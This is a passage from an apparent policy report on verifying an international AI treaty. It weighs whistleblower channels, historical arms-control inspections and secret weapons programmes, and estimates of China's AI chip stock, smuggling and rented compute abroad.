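To make it safer to report secret projects, Scher suggests secure, anonymous channels and asylum for informants and their families. He also suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body would need its own funds for this, since a state caught cheating may not pay a fine. Beri and Baker propose that the United States offer foreign AI whistleblowers the visas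 it reserves for people who help in criminal cases.

Asylum only helps people who can leave the country, and The Information reported in 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had been told to hand in their passports. Asylum also attracts liars. An Iraqi engineer known as Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, told intelligence officers about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the United States used his story to justify invading Iraq in 2003. An inspectorate would have to check each tip against other evidence without revealing who had sent it, which is slow.

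Inspectors could also interview AI staff directly, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its inspectors do at the plants they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would reassure an American, who might fear a hostile foreign interrogator, but a Chinese engineer could hardly admit to a secret project with a Chinese official listening.

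Interviews on neutral ground would remove the official from the room, but the precedent is discouraging. In November 2002, the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to take Iraqi scientists and their families abroad for interviews. They had taken no one by the time they withdrew the following March. A scientist who agreed to go would have marked himself as a possible traitor, and he couldn't bring every relative the government might punish. Routine interviews would be safer, because if dozens of engineers from every party to the treaty travelled to Geneva each year, going would not make any one of them look disloyal.

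A closed government might object that these measures amount to recruiting spies, and some of them do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* favours programmes in which staff report privately, and only on treaty violations. Scher adds an easier measure, in which leaders publicly tell officials and researchers that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. A dictator could say this insincerely, but he would still be telling his own engineers that they might one day be punished for obeying him, which would complicate any plan to cheat.

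If these protections worked, they would probably help most in closed states, because people in open ones already have lawyers, newspapers and some legal protection. The protections would then narrow the gap in b without more inspections of data centres.

### Why the concealment advantage may be small

Sceptics of a large concealment advantage start from the size of a serious project. A large cluster needs a lot of power, cooling equipment that shows up in photographs, and chips that a treaty might trace from the factory. It also needs people. Suppose each insider is equally likely to expose the project, independently of the others. The invented 60% and 20% would then fit a project with 1,000 insiders if each had a chance of about 1 in 1,100 of exposing it in a given year in the open state, and 1 in 4,500 in the closed one. Changing the number of insiders changes the gap:

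| Insiders | Chance of exposure in a year, open state | Chance of exposure in a year, closed state |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 20% |
| 10,000 | Over 99% | 89% |

A project with 10,000 insiders would probably be exposed even if its staff were frightened, while one with 100 would probably stay secret in any society. Openness makes the most difference for projects between these sizes. The estimated chance of exposure in a closed state is probably too high for large projects, because it treats insiders as independent when a government can choose loyal people and watch them closely.

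The number of insiders may also be falling. Scher estimates that the world has perhaps tens of thousands of relevant researchers, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice if several hundred dropped out of sight. But he expects AI systems to do a growing share of the research, and conscience and fear for family don't affect whether software leaks. A project staffed mostly by AI would move towards the top row of the table, where the chance of a leak is low in both kinds of state. Some research already needs very little equipment. Scher cites a finding that developers could have made about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and he knows of no method that would reliably find clusters that small in any country.

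The assumed leak rate for open societies may also be far too high. In 2016, the physicist David Robert Grimes used three American scandals to estimate that each person involved in a secret had about a four in a million chance per year of exposing it. At that rate, a project with 10,000 insiders would have only a 4% chance of exposure in a year. Grimes counted whole workforces, including many people who knew nothing, so the rate among people who knew the secret must be higher. But even at ten times his rate, a project of 1,000 people would have only about a 4% chance of exposure in a year.

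Democracies have kept large secrets. Around 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park and its outstations, where Britain broke German codes during the Second World War, and the public did not learn what they had done until the 1970s. The United States flew the F-117 stealth fighter for seven years before admitting it existed. Patriotism and the fear of prison seem to have kept people quiet, but wartime loyalty may be a poor guide to how engineers would behave on a project that broke a treaty their own government had signed.

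The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people, most of whom did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. American newspapers had agreed to censor themselves and kept the secret until Hiroshima. But physicists inside the project had been reporting to Soviet intelligence for years, so Stalin already knew about the bomb when Harry Truman told him in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon.

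## What past treaties show about who resisted inspection and who cheated

Governments have argued about inspectors since the 1920s, and enough archives have opened for historians to compare what some governments said with what they hid. The record is small and none of it concerns AI, but it is the best available test of the common beliefs that closed societies refuse inspection while open ones welcome it, and that closed societies cheat more and hide it longer.

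### Open Skies and the test ban

In 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange maps of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. *Eisenhower Presents His Open Skies Plan* recounts that Nikita Khrushchev called this an "espionage plot".

The Soviet objection to Open Skies had some merit. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* accepts that Eisenhower sincerely feared a surprise attack and wanted to make one less likely. But the United States already had the weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked an accurate list of their locations, which Open Skies would have supplied. A year after Moscow refused, American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet territory without permission.

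The two sides also disagreed about what inspectors should check. Soviet negotiators said they would accept strict control over disarmament but not over the armaments that remained. The Americans considered this nearly useless, because a government could scrap 100 bombers in front of inspectors and hide another 200. An AI treaty could face the same dispute if a government let inspectors watch it dismantle one cluster but not look for others.

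SIPRI cites a count of verification proposals from these decades in which 20 of 22 American proposals and six of nine Soviet ones included some intrusive method. The figures are weak evidence of either side's sincerity. For example, President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if Moscow suggested banning missiles with several warheads, and his chief negotiator thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would probably refuse.

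The main dispute in the nuclear test ban talks was over how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the United States suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union three. The Soviets withdrew their offer in 1961. Late in 1962, the American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed the number with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, with no interpreter present. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets came away thinking he would accept two to four, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev then wrote to President Kennedy to accept the offer he believed the Americans had made, but Kennedy had made no such offer. By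 February 1963, the Americans had come down to seven and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

The difference between three visits a year and seven mattered little technically. If 50 tremors a year were ambiguous and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would catch a single disguised test 6% of the time, and seven would catch it 14% of the time. Real inspectors would have chosen better than chance with either number of visits. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued in March 1963 that better seismology had made the American demand look unwarranted.

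Kennedy needed the Senate's support, and his military chiefs expected the Soviets to cheat. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, quote his defence secretary recalling an argument that Moscow could test bombs behind the moon. In July, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered, and compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat the mice but leave the bacon. Negotiators then took ten days to agree on a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors. Underground testing continued for three more decades. A few more inspections probably wouldn't have prevented this, because the American chiefs supported even the limited treaty only in return for a large programme of underground tests.

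### When Moscow said yes

The Soviet position on inspection changed in 1987, during negotiations on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty would eliminate American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these were on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss, so the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The National Security Archive (2019), which published documents from both governments, reports that Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting. In April, Mikhail Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more thorough system than Washington was ready for.

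American officials now faced the prospect of Soviet inspectors in their own factories. A diplomat recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that parts of the Reagan administration had argued for "anywhere, anytime" inspections because they didn't want a treaty and thought the demand was unrealistic. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA recommended doing without inspections. In August, the administration stopped demanding short-notice visits to all relevant facilities and asked for access to only a handful of preselected ones.

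Under the final treaty, each side stationed inspectors around the clock at one of the other's factories. The Soviets chose a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. It was the only American defence plant ever to host continuous Soviet inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans chose the missile factory at Votkinsk, which was then closed to foreigners. Votkinsk also made a missile the treaty allowed, so the Americans devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the technical details of a permitted one. The monitoring lasted until 2001. Under the treaty, the Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans destroyed 846.

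According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet position changed because political leaders decided that their generals had opposed inspectors largely to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to reveal but would not affect the balance of power. Moscow had similarly dropped its objection to American spy satellites in 1963. SIPRI thinks the most likely reason is that Soviet leaders saw how useful their own satellites would be.

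A one-party state can admit inspectors when its leaders think the exposure is tolerable. But Soviet consent to inspection under the INF Treaty was poor evidence that the country was complying with its other treaties. When Soviet inspectors began work in Utah under that treaty, their government was running a large biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

Democracies resisted inspectors for similar reasons. Between the world wars, Britain's Admiralty warned that a visit might reveal how far its stocks of war material had run down. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials feared that if the French saw the inventory, they would stop believing Britain's promise to help defend them against Germany. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. But France,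 also a democracy, insisted on inspection because it feared German rearmament. The naval treaties of the period needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build in open yards, where spies and newspapers could count them.

In these disputes, a government's attitude toward inspection depended on what inspectors would find and whom it feared. Closed governments usually have more to conceal, which probably explains much of the Soviet record, but Britain, which had a free press, was not eager to open its depots either.

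### Newspapers as inspectors

Cold War American writers often argued that the press and Congress already inspected the United States, while no one did the same in the Soviet Union. Shearer (1985), a US Air Force colonel, made this argument at length in *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control*. He pointed out that Soviet analysts could read congressional hearings, Pentagon reports and magazines such as *Aviation Week*. The United States, by contrast, faced a society that tightly controlled information. Shearer thought it would be very hard for the United States to develop any weapon in secret, and that if the weapon also broke a treaty, it would have practically no chance of being approved and funded.

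*The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, made the same case and concluded that the United States should demand prompt access to any suspicious Soviet site. Shearer instead suggested that the United States could let Soviet inspectors in first, without asking for the same in return, to get Moscow used to the idea.

Part of Shearer's argument was wrong when he published it, because his own service was then secretly flying the F-117 stealth fighter. But no treaty forbade the aircraft, and his narrower claim that Americans would expose a treaty violation has some support.

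- In 1970, Nixon ordered the destruction of the country's toxin weapons. A CIA scientist kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, and a Senate committee made this public in 1975.
- In 1985, the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty that would have allowed tests of space-based defences. Senators objected that they had approved a different treaty, and Congress refused to pay for the tests.
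- In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The government called the work defensive, but some arms control experts thought it broke the Biological Weapons Convention.

The American system caught all of these, though two took about four or five years. That is a decent record for a system nobody designed for this purpose. But it depends on officials, legislators or reporters disapproving of the violation, and they might not disapprove of a secret AI project they believed was keeping the country ahead of China.

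American openness did not necessarily reassure Moscow either. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had wrongly believed the Americans were still making such weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that the FBI and the US Army had made matters worse by feeding Soviet intelligence false stories of a secret American programme until 1971, although he doubts that this affected Soviet policy. Newspapers can reveal a weapons programme, but if they report none, a suspicious rival can still assume that one is being kept secret.

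### Seven secret programmes

The table compares secret programmes run by four closed governments with three run in more open societies. Some of these programmes broke treaties, while Israel's broke only assurances given to friendly governments.

| Programme | Checks in force | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | None | 14 years (1975–1989) | A laboratory director who defected |
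| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | Satellites | 18 months to several years | An American satellite |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons programme | Routine inspection of declared material | About 10 years (1981–1991) | Defeat in war, then inspectors with much wider access |
| Syrian chemical weapons kept after 2013 | Inspection of declared sites | From months to 11 years | Chemical traces, new attacks, and the government's fall |
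| Israeli nuclear work at Dimona | Occasional American visits | Reactor about 2 years, plutonium plant about 20 | Spy planes and other intelligence, then a technician |
| South Korean nuclear experiments | Routine inspection of declared material | 4 years for the latest, 22 for the oldest | South Korea's own report under stricter rules |
| German military work in the Soviet Union | Allied inspectors in Germany | About 4 years (1922–1926) | A British newspaper and a German politician |

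**Soviet biological weapons.** The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its programme just before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Leitenberg estimates that the later programme had 40 to 50 facilities. The treaty had no inspections because Washington and Moscow had removed on-site verification from the British draft. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Proof came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. CISSM (2013) identifies him as the director of one of the four main institutes.

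The programme continued after it was exposed. American and British leaders and diplomats raised it with Moscow as many as 15 times in the next two years. Gorbachev knew about the weapons but denied that they existed, and his own officers habitually lied to him. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to close it, but three military laboratories were still shut to outsiders in 2014.

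The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built the ten-storey Krasnoyarsk radar deep in Siberia, facing inwards, where it might have helped to direct a missile defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that a satellite first spotted it in July 1983, after several years of construction. Dewey put the delay in detection at about 18 months and blamed it on American analysts not knowing to look there.

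Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. Soviet officials conceded in an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, that it broke the treaty. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted this in public only in October 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that he compared the building's size to that of the Egyptian pyramids. The United States had known about the violation for six years but had been unable to get the Soviets to admit it.

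Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the programme involved about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and cost perhaps $5–10 billion. International inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, where Iraqi scientists were also doing secret weapons research, but the inspectors' job was to check the material Iraq had declared. The IAEA recalls years of press speculation before the war but no hard information.

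Iraq's programme is a hard test of the leak rates assumed earlier. At one exposure a year for every 4,500 insiders, a closed state with 27,000 insiders would almost certainly be caught in the first year. Most of Iraq's workers presumably did not know what they were building, but even if only 1,000 did, the chance of ten years without an exposure would be about 11%. Either Iraq was lucky or people under Saddam Hussein were much less willing to talk than assumed.

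Iraq also planned to exploit the inspection schedule. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes a plan to seize reactor fuel after a routine inspection in November 1990 and turn it into bomb material by April 1991. Iraq's declaration would have been accurate on the day inspectors checked it. A state could misuse a legal computing cluster between inspections in the same way.

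Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors soon found traces of nerve agents that it had not declared, and in April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. International investigators blamed the government, and Russia then blocked the renewal of their mandate. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors listed more than 100 places that might have been part of the programme, compared with the 27 he had declared.

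Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It began building the Dimona reactor with French help in the late 1950s, and American intelligence had identified it by the end of 1960. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion said it was for peaceful research. American scientists visited during the 1960s, but their hosts concealed an underground plant for separating plutonium. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave photographs of it to London's *Sunday Times* in 1986. Israeli agents kidnapped him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel has elections, independent courts and a combative press, but it was a closed society on nuclear matters, which military censors kept out of the press.

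In 2004, shortly after accepting rules that required fuller reporting, South Korea told inspectors that its scientists had separated plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium in 2000, well under a gram of each. The plutonium experiment took place under a military dictatorship, but the uranium work took place in a democracy, which had earlier turned down inspectors' requests to visit its laser laboratories.

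**Weimar Germany** is a better example of a democracy breaking arms limits on a large scale, though it had accepted the limits only after losing the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles denied Germany an air force, tanks and poison gas, so its army developed all three in secret with Soviet help. The Allied inspectors in Germany could not enter the Soviet Union, though British and French officials thought they were doing their job well. The *Manchester Guardian* exposed the cooperation in December 1926, and the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann denounced it in parliament days later. The work continued until 1933. In 1931, a German court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to 18 months in prison over an article about the secret air force.

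Closed states ran the larger programmes, including most of the frightening ones. The time to discovery depended less clearly on whether a state was open or closed. Israel hid its plutonium plant for longer than Iraq hid its whole programme, while a satellite found the Siberian radar within a few years because it was enormous and stood outdoors. Every cheat had at least a year and a half before discovery, except Syria, where the first evidence appeared sooner. A forbidden training run might take only a month, so even the quickest of these discoveries would probably have come too late unless someone noticed the cluster being built.

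### Why Iraq acted guilty

After the 1991 war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a notice for a seminar by political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, says that Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons that summer and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards. Iraq then obstructed inspectors for years, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

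Iraq lied at first. Until October 1991, it denied that its site at Al Atheer was for weapons work, and it released much more about its nuclear programme only after Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq also destroyed its weapons in secret, so it had no good proof that they were gone.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) argues that confessing to more would have confirmed that Iraq had lied and probably left the sanctions in place, but that the sanctions would also have stayed if it confessed to nothing more. Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials. After he ordered full cooperation in August 1995, some of them went on behaving as if they had something to hide.

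Coe and Vaynman put more weight on Saddam's fear of a coup. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to search them, but he also slept there. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, also protected him. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this sort. Most senior American officials read the obstruction as a sign of weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam feared a coup.

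American officials were right about the facts of Iraq's obstruction but misjudged how Saddam would behave if he had no weapons. Suppose an official thinks Iraq is equally likely to have weapons or not, and expects it to obstruct inspectors 90% of the time if it does. If he thinks an Iraq without weapons would obstruct them only 10% of the time, obstruction should raise his estimate of the probability that Iraq has weapons from 50% to 90%. But if a dictator who has no weapons but fears assassination would obstruct them 70% of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 56%.

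Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq meant to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so its rivals were right to distrust its intentions.

### Counting violations by type of government

Arms control has had too few violations for good statistics. The closest thing to an official list comes from the IAEA. Between 1991 and 2011, its board declared six states in breach of their inspection agreements (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), none of which was a democracy when it committed the breach.

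That is weaker evidence than it looks, because so many governments were undemocratic. If two thirds of the governments under inspection were, which is roughly right for the 1980s, six random violators would all be undemocratic about 9% of the time. The result also depends heavily on one debatable decision in 2004, when the board chose not to declare South Korea in breach over a fraction of a gram of uranium. If it had, and South Korea were counted as a democracy, the chance of finding at least six undemocratic governments among seven random violators would be about 26%.

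Political scientists have larger samples for other kinds of agreement, and their results conflict.

| Study | What it compared | Finding on type of government |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds (2003) | Whether states kept alliance promises in wars from 1816 to 1944 | Democracies broke them less often |
| Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) | Whether allies joined each other's wars | Democracies were less reliable |
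| Simmons (2000) | Whether members of the International Monetary Fund kept a promise not to restrict payments | Rule of law improved compliance, but democracy by itself did not |
| Hathaway (2002) | Human rights in 166 countries over nearly 40 years | Ratifying a treaty often made no difference, with better results in full democracies |
| Singh and Way (2004) | Which of 154 countries sought nuclear weapons from 1945 to 2000 | Democracy made little difference |
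| Way and Weeks (2014) | Nuclear weapons programmes by type of dictatorship | Dictators with highly personal rule were much likelier to have one |

Leeds and two colleagues found in 2000 that states kept their wartime alliance promises about three quarters of the time, so most governments of every kind were fairly reliable. She thinks democratic leaders are punished more at home for breaking their word. Gartzke and Gleditsch reply that voters change their minds and elections replace the leaders who made the promise.

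Simmons's result is the most relevant to openness. She found that elections did not make governments keep their monetary promises, and that democracies complied slightly less once she controlled for the strength of the legal system. Governments with independent courts and respect for law were more likely to comply. Way and Weeks similarly suggest that "authoritarian" is too broad a category. Saddam and Muammar Gaddafi could start a weapons programme with few people able to object, while a ruling party with strong institutions might restrain its leader. It is debatable which description fits China under Xi Jinping.

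None of these studies measured secret cheating under an inspected arms treaty. A government that stays out of an ally's war does so openly. Seeking a nuclear weapon is closer to secret cheating, but it is not always a breach, since Israel, India and Pakistan never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The states in such samples also chose which treaties to join. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined Simmons's monetary data and found that much of the apparent effect of signing arose because many of the states that signed would have complied anyway. Democracies might also look more compliant than they are if they avoid promises they don't expect to keep. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty at almost no risk of exposure, because the treaty had no inspectors and no domestic newspaper would investigate.

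### The cheating nobody found

All of this evidence comes from discovered violations. If closed societies hide violations better, a larger share of their cheating is missing from the record. Suppose 90% of violations by open societies eventually come to light, but only 50% of those by closed societies do. The table's four closed cases would then imply about eight actual violations, and its three open cases just over three.

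The times to discovery have the same flaw, because they include only programmes that were eventually exposed. A programme that a government has hidden for 40 years contributes nothing to the average.

But the evidence is also biased in the other direction. Western intelligence agencies spent far more effort searching the Soviet Union and Iraq than searching one another's countries, so they were more likely to find violations there. Some of the best evidence about closed states also became available after they had collapsed or lost a war. Investigators searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, the Soviet archives partly opened in the 1990s, and Romania's new government reported the old one's secret plutonium work. No one has had similar access to the files of the United States, Britain or France. China's archives have not opened in this way either, and they matter more for an AI treaty than Iraq's.

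At least one possible violation by a democracy remains unresolved. On September 22, 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash, like that of a nuclear explosion, over the far southern ocean. A White House panel thought it was probably not a bomb, but many intelligence analysts thought it was. Suspicion fell on Israel, perhaps working with South Africa. Both had joined the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Israel has never acknowledged a test, and the United States has never publicly accused it of one.

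## Whether control of the chip supply chain offsets concealment

Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme for about ten years, but it couldn't make everything the programme needed and bought centrifuge parts and know-how from German companies. A government running a secret AI project can put its data centre inside a mountain and frighten the staff into silence, but it still needs chips, and it would probably depend on foreign suppliers even more than Iraq did.

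Companies in five places make most of what an AI chip requires. Nvidia, in California, designs the leading chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC's most important machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron supply other tools. SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that this concentration helps make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms.

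If suppliers abroad keep records of chip sales, a closed society loses part of its concealment advantage. The Chinese government has no power over a sales ledger in California, even though it can silence an engineer in Guizhou. How much these records help verification depends on how accurately outsiders can count the chips.

### Counting what could be hidden

The most a state could be hiding is everything it has acquired minus everything outsiders have accounted for:

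possible hidden stock = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic output − declared and inspected chips − retired chips

Because chips differ in power, analysts convert them to H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's rated speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The table gives estimates of the chips China had acquired by about the end of 2025, in these units. The figures for legal imports and domestic output come from ChinaTalk, and the smuggling figure comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

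| Source of chips | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1,600,000 |
| Domestic output | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Total | About 2.0 million | Roughly 1.5–3.0 million |

The range for the total assumes that the three errors are independent. If all three figures were too low, the total could be higher still.

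Suppose China joined a treaty and declared 1.7 million H100 equivalents, inspectors counted them all, and China showed that another 100,000 had worn out. The possible hidden stock would then be about 200,000, enough for two of the 100,000-chip clusters that could finish the hypothetical forbidden run in a month. But the true figure could be anything from zero to 1.2 million. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest in China, has about 81,000, so the hidden chips could fill nearly 15 sites of that size.

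Uncertainty in a single figure can be large enough to hide a cluster. If analysts estimate that Chinese factories made 800,000 chips, give or take 25%, they could be off by 200,000 chips, enough for two clusters of 100,000. To rule out one such cluster in a stock of two million chips, they would need to know the total to within 5%, or to within 0.5% to rule out a patient cheat with 10,000 chips.

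Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1% measurement error would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Chips are easier to count than plutonium in solution because they are separate items with serial numbers, so a factory can know its output exactly. The errors in the table are large because outsiders are working without the factory's records.

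A government could also cheat by reporting working chips as scrapped and moving them to a hidden site. Nobody has good figures on how fast AI chips wear out. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days, equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year, though many of those chips probably returned to service. In a stock of two million, the difference between losing 5% and 9% a year is 80,000 chips annually, about enough for a site the size of Horinger. To verify reported losses, inspectors would have to see the dead chips or watch them being crushed.

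Beijing's own total may not settle how much AI computing China has. A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate pointed to an official speech that put the total at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. That could mean about 1.6 million H100s or only 800,000, because the figure, like the official total for Horinger, depends on the number format.

The accounting is more useful against very large violations. The 1.2 million chips at the top of the range would roughly match Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, so a rival could be fairly confident that China wasn't hiding two or three data centres that size.

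### How export controls affect the count

Analysts know legal imports best because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, a much slower chip designed to comply. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, according to ChinaTalk, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. Washington began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 but relented in July. China then restricted imports of the chip.

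The next attempt also stalled. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began considering licences for the H200, which has about the same rated speed as the H100 but more memory. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could permit up to a million chips, which would have roughly tripled the legal imports in the table. But Tom's Hardware reported in the spring that none had shipped. The American government required buyers to use the chips only inside China, while the Chinese government had told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

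Export controls that ban legal sales reduce the number of chips China gets, but they also make verification harder by pushing some of the remaining trade into smuggling, the category that analysts measure least precisely. A licensed chip has a serial number, a named buyer and an entry in Nvidia's accounts, while outsiders can't easily see any of these for a smuggled one. The table's range for smuggling is 1.3 million wide, compared with 175,000 for legal imports.

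### Smuggled chips

In the largest known case, prosecutors allege that employees of the American manufacturer Super Micro sold $2.5 billion of its servers to a front company, which sent many on to China. Epoch AI counts all of these servers as about 141,000 H100 equivalents. Holloway (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in Nvidia chip smuggling case*, reported the first admission of guilt, by a contractor, in October. The same month, Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, described an alleged $300 million scheme that used false paperwork to send servers through Malaysia and Singapore. Some of the trade begins with ordinary purchases inside the United States. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies there had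 obtained advanced chips, and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia.

Nobody knows how many such schemes remain undiscovered. Epoch AI estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the alleged cases, cut the sum to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave about 530,000 H100 equivalents. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The two figures agree fairly well, but the first depends on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling. Epoch AI based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

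One news story can change such estimates a great deal. ChinaTalk's model-based estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2025 rose from 240,000 H100 equivalents to 312,000 after the Super Micro case became public. The difference of 72,000 is nearly equal to Horinger's capacity.

Some of the best evidence of chip smuggling comes from China itself. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips under American export control. Dealers can advertise these chips because selling them is legal in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, and analysts noticed it because Chinese customs published the larger number.

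A treaty might make this evidence disappear. Undeclared chips would become contraband in China as well, so dealers would stop advertising them, and a cheating government would have a reason to alter its customs figures. Even an honest Chinese government would struggle to list chips that private companies had bought from smugglers, because the companies would fear losing them and American prosecutors could use the list to find the sellers. China might reasonably ask for an amnesty before declaring anything.

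Smuggled chips scattered among many owners are also less dangerous than the same number in one hidden cluster. One dealer told *The New York Times* that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time, and Nvidia wouldn't repair a large cluster of smuggled ones. A government could still requisition the scattered chips and put them in one building, but it would have to persuade hundreds of owners to keep quiet.

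### Computing power rented abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about a million H100 equivalents in data centres outside China, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is the largest and least certain of its figures. Much of this capacity is in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that the American company Oracle provides for ByteDance.

A Chinese developer could use these chips for a forbidden training run, even though they are not part of China's hidden stock. ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data over such distances. A reader replied that the delay shouldn't matter much, which seems right, because nearly all the communication during training is between chips in the same data centre. The developer only has to send in the program and data, and bring back the finished weights.

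Commercial privacy in open societies makes this computing harder to trace. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would disclose it. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule requiring providers to identify foreign customers, but no such rule was in force when ChinaTalk made its estimate in 2026.

American rules that took effect on November 19, 2026 address part of the problem. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. Sellers also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American. In *US to curb China’s access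 to AI chips* (2026), The Straits Times expected the rules to hurt Chinese companies that train models in Malaysia and Thailand.

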